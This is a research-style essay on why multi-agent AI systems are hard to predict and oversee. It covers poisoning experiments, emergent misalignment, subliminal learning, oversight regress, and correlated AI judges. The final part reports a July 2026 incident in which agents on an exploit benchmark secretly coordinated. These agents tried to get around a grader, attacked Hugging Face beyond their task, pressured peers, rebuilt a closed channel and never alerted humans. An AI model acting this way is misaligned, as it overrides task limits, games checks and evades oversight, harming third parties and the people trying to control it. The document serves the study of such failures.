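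Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training content of any new general-purpose model they release in the EU. For older models, they have until August 2027. In the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and list the top 10% of scraped web domains by amount of content taken. They report the amount of text only as one of three ranges, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens, so Motif 3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would fall in the same range.

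A newspaper can use such a summary to find out whether a developer took a lot of its articles, which is largely the use the EU intended. The manager could learn from it that the model's developer had scraped a freight-industry website. She still wouldn't know which pages the developer kept or what effect they had.

### Why a full list would not be enough

Suppose a developer published everything. During training, software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ batches, $B_t$ for the next batch, $L$ for the error and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the basic rule is

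$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t).$$

How a document changes the weights depends on their current values, $\theta_t$, and therefore on all the text the model trained on before it. Later batches change the same weights again. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. It has no separate set of weights for haulage contracts that an engineer could inspect.

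The agent on contract 612 treated a fuel surcharge as standard. The training text very likely includes hauliers' price lists and trade articles in which surcharges are routine, along with some legal guides that warn about them. Someone who had read all of these could guess that the model would lean towards "standard", but would find it much harder to predict whether it would do so when given a brief about price rises without notice.

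Three experiments show that small parts of the training text can have large effects on a model's behavior, so guessing that behavior from the bulk of the text is unreliable.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each training set, designed to make the model write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would get harder as training sets grew.

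For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. A person who spent a full working year reading random documents from it would have about a 4% chance of finding one. The EU summary would not help much, since it can leave out small websites.

However, gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not show that 250 documents could install a complicated behaviour in a leading model, which would be far larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different planted behaviour.

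The second experiment concerns fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without saying so. When asked questions unrelated to code, the model sometimes gave hostile answers, some of them about harming or ruling over people. It did so about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

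*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was framed as educational. The second case matters most for predictability, because a reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful training set from the educational one.

Later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned the coding task. Stopping training early avoided it in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found some loss of alignment in all four models it tested, two from OpenAI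 and two large ones from the Qwen family, which is consistent with larger models being more susceptible. Leading models are large, so the low rate among the 12 open models is probably not very reassuring. The early-stopping result is more encouraging, at least for developers who know to check for misalignment.

In the third experiment, a reader would have found nothing in the training data to explain the change in the model's behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. After training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12%. The transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

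Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think the effect is fragile. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on. With two small open models, the researchers got the effect for more animals than Cloud and colleagues had, but it depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one run, they trained a student model with a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt, but in 0.9% with a prompt that introduced it as Qwen.

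Nief and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. So the effect may be an artifact of one low-compute fine-tuning method, or it may have other causes in larger models.

In all three experiments, researchers chose the training material to produce a result or to look for one. The experiments show how much effect a small part of the data can have, but not how often ordinary data has such an effect.

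### Tracing an answer back to its source

People can use software to search 15 trillion tokens of training text instead of reading them. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes the training data of its OLMo models, released OLMoTrace. This tool takes an answer from one of these models, looks for long word-for-word matches in trillions of tokens of training text, and shows the matching documents within seconds. It is very useful for checking whether a model copied a sentence or a figure, but its makers warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the answer.

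Exact matching also fails to trace an answer to its source when the wording changes. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to claims planted on web pages when a developer has a model rewrite those pages as synthetic training data. About two thirds of the claims survived in substance. A search for the answer's wording might then lead to the rewritten page rather than to whoever made the claim, and in the number experiment it would find only numbers.

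Influence functions address cause more directly. They estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer $y$ would change if a training document $z$ counted for slightly more. To a first approximation this is

$$I(z,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z),$$

where $H$ describes how the training error curves around the finished weights. The last factor gives the direction in which $z$ pushes the weights, $H^{-1}$ corrects for how easily they move in each direction, and the first factor measures how much such a move would favour $y$.

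$H$ is far too large to compute exactly for a model with billions of weights. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), approximated it for models of up to 52 billion weights and searched a sample of the training text. They found that influence was usually spread over many documents, and that in larger models the influential documents tended to share the answer's theme more than its wording. Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google, in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), applied a related method to a whole training set, but that set had only 160 billion tokens, about a two-hundredth as many as DeepSeek's.

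Scoring documents one at a time can also mislead. If 250 documents teach a model a behaviour, removing any one of them would probably change nothing, because the other 249 would still teach it. Each document might therefore look unimportant even though the group caused the behaviour.

Interpretability research studies a model's internal activity instead of its training data. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced some of the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku took to reach its answers, including cases where it planned a rhyme before writing the line. The researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A prompt of a few dozen words could take them hours to study, while the manager's agents would have produced some 111 million tokens.

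A model's internal activity may still help predict its behaviour, even while it explains little. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning gave some indication of which questions it would answer badly afterwards. Developers could perhaps use this as a warning. None of these methods yet lets anyone work out from a training set how a leading model will handle a clause that was not in its training data.

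### One fault in a thousand agents

A single agent with an odd habit is a nuisance. In the contract review all 1,111 agents run on the same weights, so they may all have the habit. Suppose that the agent on each of the hundred freight contracts has a probability $p$ of misreading the fuel clause, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. With $n$ agents, the average number of misreadings is $np$ whatever the correlation, but the standard deviation is

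$$\sigma = \sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}.$$

For $p = 5\%$, an average of five agents misread the clause. If their mistakes are independent, $\sigma$ is 2.2, and the manager will hardly ever face more than a dozen mistakes. If the agents share the habit completely, there is a 5% chance that all hundred misread the clause and a 95% chance that none do. Even a correlation of 0.2 raises $\sigma$ to about 10.

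Correlated errors also weaken the usual remedy of having several agents do the same job. If one agent gets 5% of contracts wrong, a majority vote among three agents with independent errors would get only 0.7% wrong. If all three always made the same mistakes, the vote would still get 5% wrong, at three times the price.

Shared habits have advantages too. Once the manager has found one misread fuel clause, she knows to look for the others, and one correction to the instructions may fix them all. With a hundred human clerks, she would have a hundred different habits to find. But clerks with different habits are also likely to disagree, which might bring the question to her attention, and she gets no such warning when a hundred copies all misread the clause the same way.

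She might use models from different companies, but they may be less independent than they look. *Motif 3* reports that about 70% of that model's training text came from a public collection released by the chip maker NVIDIA, which any other developer can also use. The more shared data leads to shared mistakes, the less reliably one model can check another.

The agents in a single review cannot pass quirks to each other as in the number experiment, because their weights do not change while they work. But one generation of models could pass quirks to the next this way. DeepSeek describes training separate specialist versions of V4, then training one model to imitate them and combine their skills. If the specialists and the student share a base model, this resembles the setting in which Cloud and colleagues found hidden transfer. However, Nief and colleagues' results give some reason to expect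 little hidden transfer when developers train all the weights.

### Later training and direct tests

An engineer would probably object that raw web text matters less than all this suggests. Web text makes a model fluent and well-informed, but later training on chosen examples and rewards does much more to determine whether it asks before deleting a file. Graf and colleagues found some support for this when they planted a preference for one company over another in the web text, then trained the models further on ordinary conversations and safety examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted effect, and one ten times larger kept less than 15%. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that planted behaviour could survive harmless later training, more strongly in larger models, without showing up in ordinary capability tests. Both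 studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, so neither settles how much planted behaviour would survive in those.

If later training does dominate, the developer is better placed to predict the model's behavior, because the later data is smaller and the developer chose it. Outsiders benefit less, since companies rarely publish that data either. But emergent misalignment came from later training. Someone who read all of Betley and colleagues' coding examples could have predicted that the model would write insecure code, but almost nobody would have expected the broader misalignment.

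The best reply to the fourth premise is that it doesn't matter very much, because people can test behaviour directly. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, relying on their experience of what it did to patients. Similarly, the manager doesn't need to know why the model treats fuel surcharges as standard if she can give it twenty surcharge clauses and see how it handles them. She also needs only one test for all 1,111 agents.

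However, a test covers only the conditions the tester thought of. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. When the researchers repeated the test with a prompt that resembled the original coding data, it still gave bad answers to two of the eight questions. The wolves that appeared under one prompt and not under another are a less serious example of the same problem.

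This limits testing of a recursive system more than testing of a single assistant. The manager can test the model with the request she plans to type, but 1,110 of her agents start from briefs that other agents wrote. She could save the briefs from one review and use them as test prompts before the next. Her tests would then be much closer to the conditions her agents meet, as long as the next orchestrator divides the work in roughly the same way.

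## Using AI systems to oversee AI systems

The purchasing manager could give all 1,111 transcripts to another AI system and ask what went wrong. The system could read them overnight, notice that the agents on contracts 612 and 613 had treated similar clauses differently, and tell her which contracts to open. If she could rely on it, neither the volume of work nor the thin reports would matter much. The fifth premise is that AI overseers do not close the gap, though they probably close much of it for common mistakes. She has few ways to find out how many rare or deliberate ones an overseer misses.

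### What AI overseers do

Companies already leave most of the reading to AI overseers. Some check an agent's action before the software carries it out, like the automatic check that replaced most of Claude Code's permission prompts. Others flag finished transcripts, review code or summarise long records, as AI analysts did for the investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Others judge results by scoring an answer or choosing the better of two. Most of the research is on these judges, because their choices are easy to compare with known answers.

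Even an imperfect overseer saves a lot of work. Suppose one of the 1,111 transcripts contains a serious fault, and an overseer catches 90% of such faults but also flags 2% of the sound transcripts. The manager would get about 22 false alarms and, most likely, the real fault. Reading those 23 transcripts would take her about 115 hours, compared with 5,600 hours for all 1,111.

By reading them, she also finds out which alarms were false. But she doesn't read the other 1,088 transcripts, so she can't tell whether the overseer missed the fault in any of them.

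### The regress argument

The general form of this problem is a regress.

1. A person cannot read the work, so an AI overseer reads it for her.
2. She has good reason to trust its verdicts only if she knows how often it is right about work of this kind.
3. To find out, she would have to compare its verdicts with the work, which she cannot read.
4. She could have another AI overseer check the first, but then she would have to know how often that one is right.
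5. So however many overseers she adds, she ends up trusting one that nobody has checked.

This is a good argument against simply adding layers. But it fails if she can learn an overseer's error rate from a small part of the work, or if some check doesn't depend on an AI system's judgement, and both are sometimes possible.

In a blog post, the research group EleutherAI describes a related problem as a race. People use AI systems to build better monitors, and the monitors help keep those AI systems cooperative. This works as long as people can find and correct uncooperative behaviour. If they fall behind, they lose the AI systems' help in building better monitors.

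EleutherAI built a mathematical model of this race for AI systems that develop later AI systems. Under its central assumptions, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI work, well above the 10% that EleutherAI treats as high risk. Making detection and repair three to six times as effective would bring this share just below 10%. These figures are not forecasts, partly because the model assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today.

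In the model, observed misbehaviour usually rises with the actual amount, so the regress may not be hopeless. But every safe path has an unsafe counterpart that looks almost the same.

### Overseers weaker than the agents

The manager might prefer an older model as her overseer because people have had longer to learn its faults, but that model would then have to judge agents more capable than itself. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies this using games in which one language model tries to defeat oversight and another, usually weaker, tries to prevent it.

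They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A player with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating, which is based on people's votes in a public comparison of chatbots. They modelled skill at each game as a line that is flat for models too weak to play, rises with general ability, and is flat again once extra ability no longer helps.

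If the gap is large, people could bridge it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Let $\Delta$ be the total gap in general rating, and $A$ the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides have the same general rating. If a point of general rating adds one point to both sides' game ratings, Engels and colleagues' equations for $n$ equal steps reduce to

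$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

Using more steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. For a total gap of 800 points, if the game favours the overseer by 800 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time and four steps succeed 88% of the time. If the game favours neither side, one step succeeds 1% of the time and four steps only 0.3%. Under these assumptions, several steps beat one only if overseeing is easier than escaping oversight for models of equal ability.

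Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results of four games and calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points if it used the best number of steps.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one secret opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
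| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is the best, but it is close to useless because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The slopes of the lines are somewhat more encouraging. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, extra general ability improved the overseers more than their opponents, though in Backdoor Code it improved the opponents more.

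These rates come from calculations, and nobody ran the nested oversight itself. The models were also role-playing in games much simpler than real work. Most importantly for the contract review, every game had an opponent trying to win, whereas the agent on contract 612 made an honest mistake and hid nothing. An overseer of equal or even lower ability might well have caught the mistake. The low rates are a reason to worry about deliberate deception by more capable agents, but they are weak evidence about ordinary errors.

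### Overseers that make the same mistakes

The manager could try to reduce her risk by using two overseers. Suppose each misses a share $e$ of the faults, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss the same fault is

$$P = e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e).$$

If two AI overseers each miss 10% of problems and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will miss about 6%, so the second overseer helps much less than it seems to.

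Different language models' errors can be highly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

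An AI model that judges other models' answers will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, particularly those from the same company. It also marked down better models when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers for which people had already settled which was better. They estimated how many independent judges a panel of $n$ is worth, with an average correlation $\rho$ between errors:

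$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 with one another, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety questions, their average accuracy fell to 71%, and a majority vote among them was slightly less accurate, at 68%.

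A different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, which are cheaper and faster at grading work against written criteria. The language models also made nearly all of the errors that one of the decision models made with confidence. Some of these shared errors may come from unclear criteria or from disagreement among the people who supplied the correct grades.

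Judges may also favour work that resembles their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Showing the judges which model had written an answer changed the bias by only about 8%.

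However, much of this apparent favouritism may come from the judge's uncertainty about hard questions. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four earlier experiments and added a control. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and recorded how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a right one. They then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, uncertainty explained 89.6% of the judge's measured preference for its own work, and half the results lost statistical significance.

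Most of the models in this test were small or old, and some bias remained. But the manager gains little if the judge is confused instead of biased. If the judge runs on the same model as the agents, it is likely to be unsure about the same clauses they misread.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a problem that is easier to fix. The ten models they tested often judged the same action more leniently in a follow-up to the conversation where they had just taken it than in a fresh context. In one coding test, a working program got a higher rating than a faulty one 99% of the time in a fresh context, 92% in a follow-up and 89% when the model rated its work in the same response. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions.

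Simply telling a model that it had written the code did not produce this effect, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it. Using a fresh context is therefore an easy improvement, although it does nothing about mistakes the model would make in any context.

### What current oversight depends on

An overseer that works today may work less well with the next generation of agents. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that identifies more than twenty ways current oversight could degrade. The report is based on a review of the research, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities.

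Most of these concern properties that today's systems happen to have but that could disappear as developers change how they build and train models.

| Property | What it lets overseers do | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Models reason in readable text | See why an agent acted, and catch some cheating | Designs that reason in hidden internal states |
| Models have limited ability to game tests | Judge a model before release | Better recognition of tests, which is already happening |
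| Agents store memories and exchange messages in text | Read what agents know and tell each other | Memory in numerical form, or weights that keep changing during use |
| Harmful actions look harmful | Spot them without knowing the agent's reasons | Tasks that people find harder to understand |
| People can interpret some internal activity | Check a model without relying on its own account | Internal concepts that change or have no human equivalent |

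Readable reasoning is currently the most informative of these for monitoring. In a recursive system, text messages between agents may matter almost as much. If sub-agents passed up lists of numbers that only another model could interpret, the manager could no longer read the report on contract 612 herself. She would also have to trust any AI overseer that translated the numbers for her.

The report warns about the future. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a summary of the findings, says that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. The lead author, Taylor, personally rates current oversight as "Not great, not terrible", and thinks that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things.

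The experts used their judgement to rate how likely and how serious each change would be, and they disagreed about some of the largest changes, including whether hidden reasoning will replace readable text. Still, developers do not routinely measure many of these properties. An overseer's error rate measured last year could therefore be out of date without anyone noticing, which makes the regress harder to stop.

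### When checking is easier than doing

Checking work is often much easier than reading all of it, although the regress argument assumes the two are about equally hard. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number can be extremely hard, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying them. Similarly, if an agent reports that clause 14 of a contract allows price rises without notice, the manager can check by reading that clause.

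This applies to work that comes with its own evidence. It doesn't help much with a report that nothing is there, because no citation can show what an agent missed. Such reports include the verdict she most wants from an overseer, that no agent did anything wrong.

Some checks need no judgement from an AI system. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Its core can be small enough for people to inspect once and then reuse, so no other AI system has to check it. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. Software tests work in a similar way but cover only the cases their writers included. In accounting, a program can check that payments add up and match invoices.

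In the contract review, a program can confirm that there are 1,000 rows for 1,000 contracts and that every quoted clause appears in the right file. It cannot decide whether "from time to time" means "without notice". Mechanical checks therefore work best for mathematics, bookkeeping and much of programming, and worst for questions of meaning.

Using overseers from different developers helps less than its advocates might expect. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.40 between models from Google alone. Strong and weak models were more independent of each other, with a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the panel's effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8 judges.

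But more independence didn't always mean better verdicts. On general questions, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On safety questions, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Changing developers helps most with a quirk or flaw specific to one company's model, and less with a mistake that many models share, such as treating a fuel surcharge as standard.

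The most direct reply to the regress is to measure the overseer on cases with known answers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends testing human reviewers this way, by mixing known-bad outputs into the work they review and checking whether they catch them. The same test works for an AI overseer. If it catches 90 of 100 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The manager needs to know only the 100 answers, so the regress stops at its third step.

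*READY or Not* (2026) similarly treats the success rate of the whole review process, including the person, as something to measure or state as an assumption. It cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI systems working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A company therefore cannot assume that a good AI overseer and a good manager will do better together than either would alone.

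The manager can learn something about the judges' accuracy even without an answer key. If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on 30% of the contracts, one of them is wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) develops logical checks of this sort. They can expose bad judges that disagree, but they miss mistakes that both judges make.

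Testing an overseer works well for frequent tasks with familiar errors, as long as the test resembles the work. Khullar and colleagues warn that fixed examples can make an overseer look better than it is, because a model may judge its own new code more leniently than stored code written by others. Tests with planted faults also cover only the kinds of faults the tester thought of.

### Where to spend scarce human checks

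If people can check only a little, they should check where it helps most. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a mathematical theory of this. He separates the agents' raw success rate $\sigma$ from the success rate after review. If a reviewer catches and corrects a share $c$ of all errors, the rate after review is

$$\sigma_{\text{corr}} = \sigma + (1-\sigma)c.$$

In Azevedo's example, agents are right two thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of their errors, so the final output is right 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the final output could give more freedom to agents that fail on a third of their tasks. Azevedo calls this masking, and recommends that people decide how much to delegate based on how often the agents are right before correction. A company with a good AI overseer should therefore keep the uncorrected work as well as the corrected work.

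The same reasoning shows how much review a quality target requires. If reviewers check a random fraction $k$ of the outputs, reaching a success rate $p$ requires

$$k \ge \frac{p-\sigma}{(1-\sigma)c}.$$

Suppose the contract agents are right 95% of the time, a reviewer catches 80% of their errors, and the manager wants 98% of the rows to be right. Someone then has to review 75% of the contracts, which would take the manager 125 hours at ten minutes each. She could give the job to an AI overseer, but she would then need to know its catch rate $c$, and according to the regress argument, she doesn't know it.

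Under Azevedo's assumptions about costs, most supervised work should be of a kind that agents get right about 75% of the time. Reviewers rarely find errors when agents are nearly always right, and too much of the work needs redoing when agents are usually wrong. He also recommends correcting errors as early in the chain as possible, especially in steps that many later steps depend on.

The support for this comes from derivations, simulations and one partly reconstructed workflow, so nobody yet knows how well it works with real reviewers. But correcting early makes sense in a tree of agents, where one bad instruction can affect everything below it. The orchestrator and its ten sub-agents write 110 briefs. If each brief is a page long, the manager could read them all in under four hours. If any had dropped the words "without notice", she could correct it before any agent opened a contract.

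## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 as a test of oversight

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. OpenAI did not find out until a week after the attack ended. The attack bears on all five premises, while most of the evidence so far bears on one at a time, and much of it comes from experiments.

### What the agents did

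The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each task names one flaw that the agent has to use. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks starting July 7. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability.

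OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents all installed software from the same internal store. On July 8, one agent that was stuck on an impossible task used the store to leave a message asking for help. Others found the message and began leaving their own. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the store, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

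Much of this effort rested on a misunderstanding of how the tasks were graded. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way around it, and many attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the grading worked. Even someone who had read every agent's instructions would have been unlikely to predict this.

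Nobody had appointed a coordinator either. About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same impossible task and a much larger budget took over the first one's notes and started handing out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents' runs, Wijk and colleagues found nine that had received assignments originating with this coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere between about 17% and 48%, or roughly 200 to 575 of the 1,200 agents.

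OpenAI's staff had given each agent its own task, but they had not written any of the instructions that agents delegated through the coordinator. The purchasing manager, by contrast, had written the first instruction in the delegation chain.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters, which looked for agents that had nearly used up their budgets and pressed them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. Some of those agents crashed or ended their runs as a result. To manage shared work, the agents developed rules such as holds and vetoes, but these worked unevenly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, heard none and went ahead. Another asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent objected that this would manipulate a person.

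Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. This supports the third premise, although they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them joined in. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An automated search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none of them did. If 700 employees of a company had joined such a scheme, at least one would probably have told somebody.

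### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives most of the dates. OpenAI had several chances to notice, the first more than six weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed, did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | OpenAI | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | OpenAI | After an alert, responders traced unusual activity to an ExploitGym run and found a message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
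| July 5–7 | OpenAI | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the software store; staff rebuilt the store and resumed the tests |
| July 13 | Hugging Face | Locked the agents out |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | Disclosed the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI | After another alert, began stopping the tests, without yet connecting them to Hugging Face |
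| July 20 | OpenAI | Found evidence that its agents were involved and told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI | Disclosed its part in the attack |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Published their reports |

OpenAI learned partly by chance that it was responsible for the attack. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so while responding to the attack, which is how OpenAI made the connection, as Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

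In June, a monitoring tool alerted responders that something was wrong without anyone having to read thousands of transcripts, and they found both the run and its message board. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the messages were still "not apparent" to the leaders in charge of incident response. The information was lost in communication between people rather than between agents.

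The repair in July shows that people can see what agents have done and still fail to predict what they will do next. OpenAI's staff replaced the software store, which wiped the old messages, and closed the routes the agents had used. But the research model had gone through training while an earlier message board was in use, and it kept the habit of looking for a channel. Within about two days, agents running on it set up a new board by a different method.

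But stopping the agents took little understanding of them. Hugging Face locked them out a week before OpenAI told it whose they were. On July 19, OpenAI began shutting down the tests before it knew about the connection. If the on-call staff had done the same on June 27, they would have stopped that run without knowing why the agents were talking to each other, though OpenAI might still have started another run with the same model later.

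### Reconstructing the attack

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two independent research groups. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16, trying to find out what the agents had done and why.

They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each were only one million tokens, a person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 32 working years. The agents also exchanged about 63,000 messages, not counting the shared files. A person could skim these in 175 hours at ten seconds each, but most were strings of abbreviations that meant little without the surrounding transcripts, even though other agents often seemed to understand them at once. This is a mild case of what Horvitz and West call interactional opacity. The agents were still using English words, but a person could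 no longer follow the conversation by reading it.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large nested trees of sub-agents. The whole analysis used about $400,000 of model credits, or some $300 per transcript. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, and wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues say they also lacked the time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

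They acknowledge that their analysts were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the seriousness of the incident, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

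The investigators also had no protection against an analyst that misled them on purpose, which is the problem the regress argument describes. Their analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents, so some copies of the model were reporting on others. The investigators noticed no lies, but they were not confident that they would have.

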